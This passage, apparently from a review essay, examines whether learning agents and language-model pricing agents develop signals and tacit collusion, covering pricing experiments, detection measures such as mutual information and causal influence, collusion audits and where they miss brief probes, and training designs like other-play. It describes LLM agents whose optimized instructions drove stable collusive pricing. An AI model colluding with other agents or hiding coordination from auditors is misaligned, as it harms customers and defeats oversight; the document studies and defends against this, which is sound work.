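E is calculated from two runs of the market that start from the same point, one with a forced price cut and one without. It is the sum, over 25 rounds, of how much lower the rival's prices were in the run with the cut. E_myopic is the same total for an imaginary seller that always sets the most profitable price given its rival's last price.

In the runs with a permanent partner, visible prices and no messages, correcting for ordinary competition reduced the response from 6.99 price steps to 3.61, so nearly half of what looked like punishment was ordinary competition. In another group of runs, the correction reduced the response from 5.16 to −2.04, so the rivals cut prices less than an ordinary competitor would have. The researchers could not tell whether keeping the same partner made punishment more likely. Their experiment had only about an even chance of detecting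 the smallest effect they considered important.

Their results also make the stranger test harder to interpret. When agents with a permanent partner met a different agent, their profits fell by 0.18 of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. The fall was 0.33 for agents that could see prices and only 0.02 for those that could not, as one would expect if agents without price information were not responding to their rivals anyway. But in a later test with the simpler agents, those that had trained with changing partners also lost 0.18 when they met complete strangers, compared with 0.28 for those with a permanent partner. Some of the fall in a stranger test may therefore reflect a general difficulty with unfamiliar rivals rather than the loss of a private convention.

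### Climbing back by matching small rises

High prices also depend on how the agents learn. When Arslan and colleagues removed the Q-learning table and trained the language model by policy gradient alone, its prices stayed near the competitive level and never reached a pattern they counted as collusive. But Frick (2026) reports in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that another policy-gradient method raised profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods. Those agents charged high prices regardless of what their rival did, so they were not signaling either.

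Frick's main experiment used soft actor-critic, a method in which one neural network estimates the value of each price and another chooses prices. Unlike a Q-learning table, which treats 1.50 and 1.51 as unrelated options, these networks can apply what they learn about one price to similar prices. They also learn where to explore more or less. After 50,000 periods, the average profit gain was about 30%, below the 40% that sellers would get by choosing prices at random.

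In 36% of forced-deviation tests, undercutting for one period was not profitable. Frick found that in these cases the rival usually cut its price for one period, and then both agents gradually raised theirs. Because they remembered only the last two prices, they could not track how long a punishment had lasted. Instead, when both had charged the same low price, each responded with a slightly higher one, and they repeated this until they reached their old prices. The recovery worked only if both agents matched each other's increases.

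These small rises resemble the robots' sidesteps. An agent risks little with each one and can lower its price again if its rival does not follow. The rises are the best evidence so far that learning algorithms can develop such an exchange on their own. But the agents may have learned only to respond to a pair of equal prices, without either one raising its price to influence the other. Frick's description also covers only the cases where undercutting was unprofitable, and the agents did not face unfamiliar rivals. In one run Frick examined in detail, the agents returned to the high price after a small deviation, but a larger one led both to a price near the competitive level.

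### Software that tests rivals in real markets

Some commercial pricing software raises prices briefly because people designed it to. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* studies repricing tools, which adjust online sellers' prices automatically. Sellers on Amazon who started using such a tool cut their prices by 17% on average, and market prices fell by 10%. To escape this competition, the companies behind the tools developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a price to try to get rivals to raise theirs. The timing of the resets varied almost at random, and this variation shows that resets do lead competitors to raise their prices.

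A reset is a clear probe, since the seller gives up some sales temporarily and can return to undercutting if nobody follows. It is also a signal under the definition used for animals and robots, since the companies keep the strategy for the response it produces. The rival does not have to recognise the price increase as an offer, because a program that always charges slightly less than the cheapest competitor will raise its own price as soon as that competitor does.

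*Learning to Collude in a Pricing Duopoly* describes an algorithm that Meylahn and den Boer designed to test whether a rival will cooperate. It builds on a standard optimization method that tries small changes to the current price and moves in the direction that earns more. The researchers derived limits on the prices and revenues that result when both sellers use the algorithm and when only one does. The algorithm learns how its rival behaves, but its designers built in the search for cooperation.

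The German petrol market is harder to interpret. Frick reports that Assad and colleagues found that average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors had all adopted pricing algorithms. Margins did not change significantly when a station adopted one alone. The increase took about two years, which suggests that the algorithms or the people who managed them were learning. But margins could have risen in the same way whether stations signaled, punished undercutting or merely became coupled, and firms rarely disclose how their software works.

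The simulations and the German data also differ in speed. If a seller changes its price once an hour, a million periods take 114 years and Frick's 50,000 take almost six. Sellers could train their programs in a simulation first, but the tests against strangers suggest that much of what the programs learned would not carry over to a new rival. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) question whether Q-learning systematically learns to collude. Frick adds that, by their argument, firms might avoid Q-learning because a rival could exploit the program while it was still exploring.

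### Language models that set prices

A language model can start with some information about what a price rise means, so it may not need such long training. Fish and colleagues (2024) had language models set prices, without further training, in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. According to Arslan and colleagues, prices rose above the competitive level, and each agent's price followed its rival's previous one in a way that looked like reward and punishment. A seller that is only competing also follows its rival's price to some extent, so this pattern alone is weak evidence of signaling.

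Arslan and colleagues also tested four untrained language models. Two versions of Qwen2.5 earned more with a permanent partner than with a new partner each round, as long as the instructions left out the rival's price. Much of the difference came from the low prices that agents charged when their partners changed. The smaller version's profits with a permanent partner were only slightly above those from random prices. The other two models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, charged high prices with either kind of partner, which shows that a model can charge high prices without adapting to its rival.

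In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) used a separate language model to improve the instructions that two pricing agents shared. Both agents ran on GPT-5.2 and could see each other's prices but not profits. After they had set prices in four simulated markets for 30 periods each, that model read their records and rewrote the instructions to increase profits. Tian told it not to hide secret messages in them. Tian repeated this process three times.

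The instructions came to include something close to a policy for cheap reversible actions. The first revision told the agents to try prices near their current one, confirm the results and undo a change if sales collapsed. The second told them to "ratchet" their prices upward when a competitor's prices drifted up. The third recommended short experiments and a faster return to the best known price, and told the agents to stop testing higher prices after a couple of weak results.

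These rules cover both a trial price rise and the response to it. If one agent tries a higher price to learn about demand, the other may follow, which gives the first a reason to keep the increase. But one optimizer read both agents' records and gave both the same instructions, so they did not develop the rules separately. Some artificial teams similarly get a shared code from their designers.

The new instructions made prices more stable and brought each agent closer to its monopoly profit, but they did not significantly change total profit. The agents behaved similarly in four new markets, though always with a partner that had the same instructions. Tian reports no forced-deviation test, so it is unclear whether an agent would have followed a price rise that its rival made only to see what happened.

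### Which systems have been shown to signal

The resetting software on Amazon is the best candidate for signaling, because it raises prices to prompt a response from rivals, and they do respond. But people designed that signal, and the software only carries it out. Among systems that learned for themselves, Frick's agents come closest to signaling, since each small price rise leads to another only if the rival matches it. Showing that they signal would require evidence that an agent raises its price because its rival tends to follow.

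The standard Q-learners respond to each other's prices but do not treat a price rise as an invitation to raise their own. Coupling may contribute to their high prices, particularly when they cannot see their rival, but it cannot fully explain them when they can. If the programs had ignored each other, they would have kept their prices high when frozen and paired with unfamiliar rivals, and in the audit they did not. They appear to have learned a convention specific to each pair without learning to signal. For prompted language models and the German petrol stations, the evidence so far is compatible with signaling but does not establish it.

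## How signaling can be detected

To establish that a move is a signal, a researcher has to show three things:

1. **The move is informative.** It varies with something the sender knows or is about to do.
2. **The receiver responds.** Its behaviour depends on whether it sees the move.
3. **The response sustains the move.** The sender keeps making the move because of what the receiver does.

Suppose a robot has to swing wide to get through a side door. The swing indicates where the robot is going, whether or not other robots are watching. If other robots learn to make room when they see the swing, it is a cue. It becomes a signal only if the robot keeps swinging wide, or does so earlier or more often, because the others make room.

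### How much a move conveys

The usual measure of how informative a move is is *mutual information*, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(S; M) = Σ p(s, m) × log₂ [ p(s, m) / (p(s) × p(m)) ]

Here p(s, m) is the probability that the sender is in state s and makes move m, while p(s) and p(m) are the separate probabilities of that state and that move. The sum runs over all combinations of states and moves. If state and move are independent, p(s, m) equals p(s) × p(m), so every logarithm is zero and the sum is zero.

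For example, suppose a robot is equally likely to turn left or right at the end of the corridor, and 90% of the time it first edges towards the side it will take. Each of the two matching combinations has a probability of 0.45, and each mismatch has 0.05. Every state and every move has a probability of 0.5, so p(s) × p(m) is always 0.25:

I = 0.9 × log₂(0.45 / 0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits

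A perfectly reliable move would carry one bit, so being wrong one time in ten loses almost half of the information.

Small samples make moves look more informative than they are. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) warns that this bias can produce false positives. If ten states and ten moves were unrelated, 500 observations would still show about 0.12 bits of mutual information on average. Researchers can estimate the bias by shuffling the moves among the observations, which destroys any real relationship, and measuring the mutual information again.

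Mutual information is also the same in both directions, so it cannot show which agent influenced the other. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026), which uses mutual information to find groups of agents with related internal states, stresses that the measure shows association, not causation.

### Signaling without listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signaling, in which an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, from positive listening, in which messages change what another agent does. Lowe and colleagues found a case where agents signaled even though no agent was listening. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues later rewarded both behaviours in training.

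In one study, pairs of agents learned to play games with two, four or eight actions per player. The payoffs changed at random every round, and both agents could see them. The agents exchanged messages, which carried no penalty, and then acted at the same time. Each agent's messages came to carry information about its own next action.

In 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games, changing the message had practically no effect on what the receiver did. Lowe and colleagues then trained new pairs of agents and replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. These agents could not influence each other, but the messages they sent were about as informative as before. The table shows the mutual information between an agent's message and its next action, in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

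| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random messages delivered | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The correlation between an agent's messages and its actions was a side effect of the agents' design. A single neural network produced both. As it learned to act, the network came to represent situations differently depending on which action they called for, and the messages differed as a result. Most of the correlation disappeared when each agent had separate networks for messages and actions. The receivers had little reason to use the messages anyway, because they could already learn about as much from the payoffs.

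Comparing the sender's move with the receiver's next action can fail to detect listening. Suppose a robot moves into an alcove when it sees a sidestep and keeps to the opposite wall when it doesn't. The alcove is on the left in half of the corridors and on the right in the rest. Over all the corridors, the robot goes left half the time whether or not there was a sidestep, so the mutual information between the sidestep and the robot's direction is zero, even though every sidestep changes what the robot does. Lowe and colleagues give a similar example and recommend measuring the response separately in each situation.

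### Changing one move and watching the response

Two agents' actions can be correlated even when neither is responding to the other. If two robots both step aside whenever a door opens, their sidesteps will coincide even if neither can see the other. A researcher can check for this by making one robot sidestep while the door is closed and seeing whether the other follows. Tests that force a pricing program to deviate from its usual price work the same way. These interventions are stronger evidence than correlations because the researcher, rather than a shared circumstance, determines when the move occurs.

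Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a measure of *causal influence*:

1. Record the situation, the sender's move and the probability of each action the receiver might take next.
2. Replace the sender's move with each alternative it could have made, keep everything else the same, and calculate the receiver's probabilities again.
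3. Average these probabilities, giving each move a weight equal to the sender's probability of making it.
4. Measure how far the receiver's actual probabilities are from this average.

The last step uses the formula

C = Σ p(a | m) × log₂ [ p(a | m) / p̄(a) ]

where p(a | m) is the probability of the receiver's action a after the actual move m, and p̄(a) is the average. If a robot makes room 90% of the time after a sidestep and 10% of the time otherwise, and its partner sidesteps in half of all encounters, the average is 50% and C is 0.53 bits. Over many encounters, C averages out to the mutual information between the two agents' actions in a given situation.

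Holding everything else constant includes the receiver's memory, because a robot that remembers an earlier collision might move aside for that reason. Jaques and colleagues therefore held constant both what the receiver observed and the internal state of its network, which is easy in a simulation. In another version, the agents had no access to each other's networks, so each learned to predict how others would react, and the reliability of the calculated influence depended on the accuracy of those predictions.

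Jaques and colleagues also rewarded agents for influencing other agents. In one of their games, the agents collected apples that appeared occasionally. Most agents wandered while they waited, but one that received the influence reward stood still unless there was an apple to fetch. When it set off towards an apple that a second agent could not see, the second agent's planned actions changed. Walking to an apple is useful in itself, but here it was also informative because the agent otherwise stood still. This comes close to meeting all three requirements, since the agent earned part of its reward from the response. However, it is a single case that the researchers picked from successful runs, and they had rewarded influence directly.

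A robot can change what a second robot does by shoving it as well as by signaling to it, so causal influence alone does not make a move a signal. Covering the second robot's camera distinguishes the two, because a shove will still affect the robot but a signal such as a sidestep will not.

Researchers sometimes hide messages from trained agents and check whether performance falls. Lowe and colleagues caution that performance may fall even if the messages meant nothing, because neural networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs. They recommend training separate agents with and without communication, as the researchers did for the pursuers that could not see each other. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes another control, checking whether messages also help mismatched partners. If they help only the original pairs, the fall in performance is less likely to come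 from a general sensitivity to missing messages. In another test from the same set, researchers change the sender's circumstances and count how often its usual message changes.

### Whether the response sustains the move

Testing a trained agent with its learning switched off can show that a move is informative and that other agents respond to it, but not why the move persists. To find that out, researchers have to let learning continue while they block the response.

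The random-message experiment by Lowe and colleagues kept listeners from receiving the real messages from the start of training. The messages stayed informative anyway, so listeners were not keeping them informative. For the robots, a researcher could copy a trained pair and continue training both copies, but hide sidesteps from the receiver in one of them. If the sidesteps fade only in that copy, the receiver's response was sustaining them. The unaltered copy is needed because sidesteps might become rarer anyway as exploration declines.

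| Test | Is the move informative? | Does the receiver respond? | Does the response sustain the move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information between the move and the sender's state or next action | Yes | No evidence | No evidence |
| Changing the sender's circumstances | Yes, with stronger evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Mutual information between the move and the receiver's next action | No evidence | Weak evidence | No evidence |
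| Forcing or replacing the move | No evidence | Yes | No evidence |
| Continued training with the response blocked | No evidence | No evidence | Yes |

Stranger tests show whether the response depends on a particular partner. Even two agents that pass every test may interpret a signal differently. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), pairs of agents learned to coordinate almost perfectly, but about half the time the sender would have reacted to its own signal differently than the receiver did. Those pairs could not adapt to new partners.

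### Auditing prices without a theory of the signal

All these tests require researchers to choose a move to examine, but a regulator may not know which price changes matter. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that avoids this problem by checking whether a seller is maximizing its profit given the market it faces.

They measure this by *calibrated regret*, which is how much more the seller could have earned per round by consistently replacing some of its prices with others:

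R = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [ (σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ) ]

Here pₜ is the price in round t, c is the cost of one unit, xₜ(p) is the quantity the seller would have sold in that round at price p, and T is the number of rounds. The rule σ replaces each price with another, for example 0.60 whenever the seller charged 0.66. The calculation holds the rival's prices fixed. If two sellers both keep prices above the competitive level, at least one could have gained by undercutting, so its regret is high whether it was fear of retaliation, a signal or a convention that stopped it.

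Replacing prices one by one matters because a simpler measure can miss collusion. In an example by Hartline and colleagues, one seller recognises customers who are unwilling to pay much and charges them 0.30. It charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. The competitive prices would be about 0.50 and 0.55. No single price for all customers would have earned the seller more, but calibrated regret shows that it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

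For each round, the auditor needs the price, the amount sold, and the probability with which the algorithm chose each possible price. The auditor can use these probabilities to estimate sales at prices the seller did not charge. For example, suppose the algorithm charges a certain price 10% of the time and sells 0.4 units whenever it does. The auditor counts 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 units in those rounds and zero in the others, which gives the correct average of 0.4.

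The seller passes if its estimated regret plus a margin of error is below a threshold. To bring the margin down to ε, it is enough to have

T = 2 × ln(2k² / α) × (k × p̄ / ε)² × (1/π + 1)²

rounds, where k is the number of possible prices, p̄ is the highest one, π is the lowest probability with which the algorithm chooses any price, and α is the permitted chance of error. With ten prices up to 1, each chosen at least 1% of the time, a margin of 0.05 and a 5% chance of error, this is almost 7 billion rounds. A seller that set a new price every second would need about 215 years. Choosing each price at least 5% of the time reduces this to about nine years, but then half of the seller's prices would be random. The formula is a guarantee for the worst case, so real audits might need much less data.

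*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removed the requirement that a seller try every price. For prices the seller never charges, the auditor assumes the highest regret consistent with the data. If the algorithm's probabilities are unavailable, the auditor can estimate them by pooling prices over periods short enough that the algorithm hardly changes.

The auditor must also know the seller's costs fairly well, because a high price can be the best response for a seller with high costs. In simulations, Hartline and colleagues found that Q-learning sellers that priced above the competitive level failed the audit when the auditor knew their costs precisely, but could pass when the auditor assumed too wide a range of costs.

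A seller that simply sets prices badly also fails the audit. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, accepts this, arguing that such prices are not competitive whether or not one calls them collusive. This position is reasonable for a regulator, but it means failing the audit is not evidence of signaling. The audit could also miss a brief probe, because a seller that gives up 1 unit of profit in one round in a thousand adds only 0.001 to its average regret.

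### Reading the policy itself

A regulator that can query the pricing programs directly learns how they would react to prices that never occurred. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) follow the programs' choices forward from every possible starting pair of prices, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did, and draw the paths as a graph.

If the programs punish undercutting, many of these paths should pass through a bottleneck of the same few low-price states. Across 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs, the size of the largest bottleneck correlated at 0.67 with how collusive the profits were. The auditor does not need to know costs, demand or even which prices are high.

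Eschenbaum and Meylahn describe this as a way to decide what to investigate, not a finding of collusion, and they offer no cutoff. A bottleneck could be an arbitrary reaction to prices that the programs rarely met in training. This caution fits the earlier audit, in which price tables filled at random often led back to the usual prices too. The method also requires programs that always respond the same way in the same state and have few enough states to check.

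### Training an outside observer

Another approach is to train a separate system to infer what the agents are conveying. In *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it had received and used the classifier's accuracy to measure listening. High accuracy could also occur because the messages and actions depend on the same circumstances. The evidence for listening is stronger if the classifier outperforms one given the circumstances but not the messages.

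An outside observer often doesn't know the circumstances in which agents send messages. Cope and McBurney (2025), in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, study an observer that sees messages and actions but not what the agents see. In their example, a speaker knows which square of a grid is the goal, and a listener has to walk there. The observer sees the message "0011" and then sees the listener move right, right and up. If the listener took an efficient route, the goal can't be in the two leftmost columns or the bottom row. Each further use of the same message rules out more squares.

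Cope and McBurney trained neural networks to make this kind of inference. The decoder guesses the goal and the listener's starting point, simulates an efficient walk between them, and adjusts its guesses until the simulated steps match the real ones. It found the exact goal for 12 of the 25 squares on a grid, came within one step for another 12, and was two steps off for the last.

The observer had a lot of help, because it knew the rules of the environment perfectly and used the same walking policy that had produced the data. The researchers had also assigned one fixed message to each goal. Ordinary moves would be harder to decode, because a sidestep may serve the robot's own task as well as convey a message. The assumption that agents act efficiently is also least reliable early in training, when much of their behaviour is random.

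### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time if what it looks for is rare. Suppose a log contains 10,000 exploratory moves, of which 10 are true probes. A detector flags 95% of true probes and wrongly flags 2% of other moves:

| | Number of moves | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True probes | 10 | 9 or 10 |
| Other exploratory moves | 9,990 | about 200 |

About 4.5% of the flagged moves are true probes. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1% for half of the flagged moves to be true probes.

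A second test helps if its errors differ from the first test's. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent, about 9 true probes and 4 false alarms would pass both tests. Two statistical tests on the same log are likely to share errors, so it would be better to reproduce the flagged moves in a simulation and see whether other agents respond.

Researchers can also limit the search to cases where signals are more likely. The screen for petrol-price signals in Sydney counted only large, isolated increases in the week before a general price rise. This makes false alarms less of a problem, but it doesn't show how often similar increases occurred at other times.

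### Keeping records of brief moves

Averaged records can hide a brief move. If one petrol station in a chain of 48 raises its price by 20 cents for three hours, its daily average rises by 2.5 cents. The chain's average rises by only about 0.05 cents, too little to notice. Recording each station's price once a day instead would catch the increase only one time in eight, on average, and would not show when it began or ended.

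Averaging over time can hide a response in the same way. Suppose a robot sidesteps in 1% of encounters, and its partner makes room 90% of the time after a sidestep and 10% of the time otherwise. The causal influence of a sidestep is about 2.4 bits, but the average over all encounters is 0.025 bits. Jaques and colleagues saw this pattern in their experiments with messages, where an agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Symbols and responses were closely related at those moments, but not across all time steps together.

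A useful log records every change as a separate event, with times precise enough to show the order of the move, any response and any retraction. For learning agents, it should also include what each agent observed, the contents of its memory, the probability of each available action, and whether the chosen action was random. With these details, researchers can replay a moment with a different move. Saved copies of the agents from different stages of training would also let researchers resume training with the response blocked, to test whether the agents kept making the move because of the response.

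## Whether training and environment design can limit probing

Designers who want to limit probing can change the agents' environment or the way they learn. Each measure weakens at least one premise of the central argument: that agents often try cheap reversible actions, that others can tell these actions from noise, that some responses lead to higher reward, and that learning preserves the pairing of action and response. A measure that weakens a premise for rival sellers usually weakens it for robots on the same team too, so the harm it does to agents that are not colluding matters as much as how well it limits probing.

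### Fees and holding times

The most direct way to limit probing is to increase the loss from each probe. A fee on each move raises c in the loss formula, a fee on reversals raises r, and a minimum holding time raises d.

Suppose an unanswered probe loses 1 and an answered one gains 20, so probing is worthwhile if the chance of an answer exceeds 1 in 21. A fee of 4 on every move raises this threshold to 5/21, or 24%. Charging the same fee only on reversals raises it to just 5/25, or 20%, because an agent whose move succeeds doesn't need to reverse it. However, a reversal fee also falls on anyone who undoes a failed experiment, such as a shop that ends an unsuccessful discount. A regulator could avoid this by charging only for withdrawn price increases.

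Fees work against the first premise, but mainly for softmax agents, since epsilon-greedy agents keep making random moves at the same rate whatever the fee. The timing of fees also matters. In the maze experiment by Kalinowska and colleagues, message fees either came too early for most pairs to learn or rose too gradually to reduce messages much.

The main objection to charging a fee for reversals is that it can make a probe more believable. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates only to exploit its partner always pays the fee, because it goes back to defecting, while a sincere agent pays only if its partner doesn't cooperate in return. If the fee exceeds the gain from exploitation, the partner can trust the offer to cooperate, so a fee meant to discourage collusion may help to establish it. Minimum holding times can also backfire. Perth's rule that prices must stand for a day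 also gave every rival a day to see them.

### Making moves harder to see

Other measures work against the second premise by hiding moves, delaying reports of them or pooling them into averages.

If rivals see only the average price of n sellers, one seller's move becomes √n times harder to notice, rather than n times, because the average also varies less than a single price. Suppose sellers' prices vary independently with a standard deviation of 3 cents, and one seller raises its price by 20 cents. That increase is 6.7 standard deviations, which a rival who sees the seller's own price could hardly miss. The average of ten sellers rises by only 2 cents, but its standard deviation is 3/√10 = 0.95 cents, so the increase is still 2.1 standard deviations. Pooling does prevent rivals from telling whether one seller raised its price by 20 cents or ten raised theirs by 2, which makes it difficult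 to match the increase exactly.

A delay works best when agents must respond before a move is reversed, as in the corridor. Sellers, however, can respond after a price increase has been withdrawn. In Sydney in April 2017, BP began the general price rise after Woolworths and Caltex had withdrawn their trial increases, so a delay of a few hours might only have slowed the exchange.

Hiding moves completely would prevent signaling, but it might not lower prices. In the experiment by Arslan and colleagues, keeping the same partner raised profits even when agents could not see their rival's price. Coupling, which limits on signaling do not address, may explain part of this. Hiding moves can also ruin teamwork. The pursuers that could not see each other failed to catch an evader only slightly faster than themselves.

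### Adding noise to moves

Instead of hiding moves, a designer can replace some of them at random. Take the robot that edges towards the side it will turn to 90% of the time, which conveys 0.53 bits. If the system replaces 20% of its moves with a random choice between left and right, the move matches the turn with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

and conveys only about 0.32 bits.

The robot can recover much of the loss by holding the move for longer. If it edges the same way for three steps and the observer goes by the direction it sees most often, the match rises to 88% and the information to 0.46 bits. Signaling through noise takes more time and more moves, but it is still possible. The noise also affects everything else the robot does, since one in ten of its left-or-right choices now goes the wrong way.

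Unlike hiding, noise may also disrupt coupling. If agents learn from the moves they actually made, random replacements work like extra exploration, which corrects outdated estimates. In the investment game that Banchio and Mantegazza analysed, an exploration rate of 20% is enough to prevent coupling when the shared pool grows by a factor of less than 1.22, but far too low when the factor is 1.8.

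### Platforms that reward price cuts

An online marketplace can make price increases less profitable by controlling which products customers see. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied two such rules in theory and with Q-learning sellers. Under the simpler rule, each customer sees only the k sellers with the lowest prices. A seller that raises its price alone may disappear from view and sell nothing, which makes an upward probe expensive. Matching another seller's increase is also risky while other sellers keep their prices low, which weakens the third premise.

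If the sellers compete, at least k + 1 of them end up charging no more than their costs. Customers gain from the lower prices but lose variety. With ten sellers, customers are better off if the platform shows four or more sellers and worse off if it shows three or fewer.

The simple rule is less reliable against collusion. Suppose the platform shows only one of n sellers, and all charge the monopoly price. The platform chooses among them at random, so each earns the monopoly profit in one period out of n on average. A seller that undercuts the others earns nearly all of that profit once, and then nothing if the others respond by cutting prices to cost. Collusion can last if the first option is worth at least as much as the second:

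1 / [n × (1 − δ)] ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold for δ, the weight that sellers give to profits one period later, is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten. Calvano and colleagues used a δ of 0.95 in their main experiment. If sellers are patient enough to keep colluding, the rule lowers prices, but not enough to make up for the lost variety.

The second rule also takes past prices into account. A seller that cuts its price gets extra customers in later periods as well, as long as it doesn't raise the price again and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. The rule thus penalizes reversing a price cut and protects the seller from retaliation. In theory, it makes collusion unsustainable even among almost infinitely patient sellers.

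In the simulations, the simple rule lowered the Q-learners' prices. Customers sometimes gained more than 35% and sometimes lost, especially when the Q-learners gave a lot of weight to future profits. The second rule lowered prices much further, and customers' gains sometimes exceeded 75%. In the published version of the paper, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) say such rules work because they disrupt the Q-learners' ability to take turns serving customers and split the profits. They did not establish whether the Q-learners had been signaling, so the results are evidence about high prices in general.

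A platform may have little reason to adopt such rules, because they require it to treat sellers unequally and raise its profits only if it charges for its service in certain ways. Its other choices can also harm customers. In simulations by Hickok (2024), a platform that used private information about demand to recommend prices to sellers' algorithms reduced customers' gains from trade by 31% on average.

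### Changing partners

A designer can also re-pair agents regularly, so that two agents rarely interact long enough to develop a convention. This works against the fourth premise and has some support from the pricing experiment in which regular re-pairing lowered profits.

But large populations that mix at random can also learn to signal, so rotating partners within a fixed group may only replace many private codes with a shared one.

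*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) addresses a related problem, how to get Hanabi agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Training a population of agents did not produce high scores with partners from other training runs. Changing what the agents could agree on worked better.

### Other-play

*Other-play* is a training method that stops agents from relying on labels that a stranger might assign differently. In one example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give 1 point and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine, but the nine are interchangeable, so strangers who do the same match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Agents trained with other-play choose the tenth lever and earn 0.9 with any partner trained the same way.

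The procedure has three steps:

1. The designers list the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling it that change nothing important. In Hanabi, these are the ways of swapping the five card colours.
2. In every training game, the algorithm draws a random relabelling for each agent. One agent's red may be the other's blue.
3. The agents learn as usual to maximize their shared reward. A rule such as "a red hint means discard" now fails, because the partner sees a different colour.

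Hu and colleagues added other-play to the Simplified Action Decoder. Agents still scored about 24 of 25 points with their training partners, but their average score with agents from other training runs rose from 2.52 to 15.32. Among agents that also had to predict which cards were playable, other-play raised that average from 17.65 to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a standard agent, averaging 9.15.

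Such results might depend on using the same code for every training run. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this in Yokai, another cooperative game. They varied the program and kept the 11 versions whose agents played well with their own partners. Agents that had not trained together averaged 4.89 points when they came from the same version and 4.85 when they came from different ones, so the variations made little difference.

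Other-play removes only conventions that depend on interchangeable labels. One agent in the Hanabi experiment used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that works however the colours are swapped. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that other-play can leave several equally good but incompatible policies, so agents need a further rule for choosing between them.

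For the same reason, other-play would probably not stop most probing. In the corridor, left and right are interchangeable, so robots could not rely on the rule "always keep left". They could still learn to move to the opposite side when a partner sidesteps, because that response depends on where the partner is, regardless of how either robot labels the two sides. Other-play would affect pricing even less, because a price rise and a price cut have different consequences and so are not interchangeable.

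### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) goes further and stops agents from inferring anything from a partner's choice of action. It trains each agent to act as if all past moves had come from a fixed *base policy*, usually one that picks moves at random, while assuming that everyone will play well from now on. If a partner hints that a card is green, the agent learns that the card is green, but it does not conclude that the partner wants it to play the card, because a random partner would have had no such purpose.

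During training, a separate model draws possible hidden cards that fit what the agent has seen, as if the base policy had chosen every past move. The algorithm then simulates both players continuing with the policy they are learning, and updates the agent's value estimates from the result. Designers can repeat the process with the trained policy as the new base policy. Agents at the second level assume that their partners act sensibly and share useful facts, and each further level lets agents infer more.

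Off-belief learning keeps agents from agreeing on arbitrary codes but still lets them communicate. Cat & Dog, the game with the light and the wall, comes from this paper. Agents that trained together used the free light, but when paired with strangers they agreed on its meaning only about half the time, earning 10 points when they agreed and losing 10 when they didn't. Off-belief agents gave up 5 points to remove the wall and earned a net 5 points with every partner.

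The table compares average scores in two-player Hanabi.

| Training | With a copy of itself | With agents from other training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |

Level 1 agents lose about 3 points by doing without conventions. Level 4 agents regain those points, but they do so by again inferring more from each other's moves.

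Hu and colleagues proved that in games where players take turns, the method always leads to the same result from a given base policy. The guarantee fails if players act at the same time, as the two robots in the corridor do, unless the designer treats one as having moved first. Hu and colleagues left games between players with different interests to future work, so it is unclear whether the method would prevent sellers from colluding, especially since a seller can respond to a rival's visible price without inferring anything hidden.

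### When agents turn to another move

A measure that blocks one kind of signal may lead agents to use another. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, tested this with off-belief agents. For each card, they subtracted the actual failure rate from the rate expected if hints had only their literal meaning. The difference, which measures how much agents benefit from information beyond that meaning, grew from 1.57 percentage points at level 1 to 21.68 at level 5.

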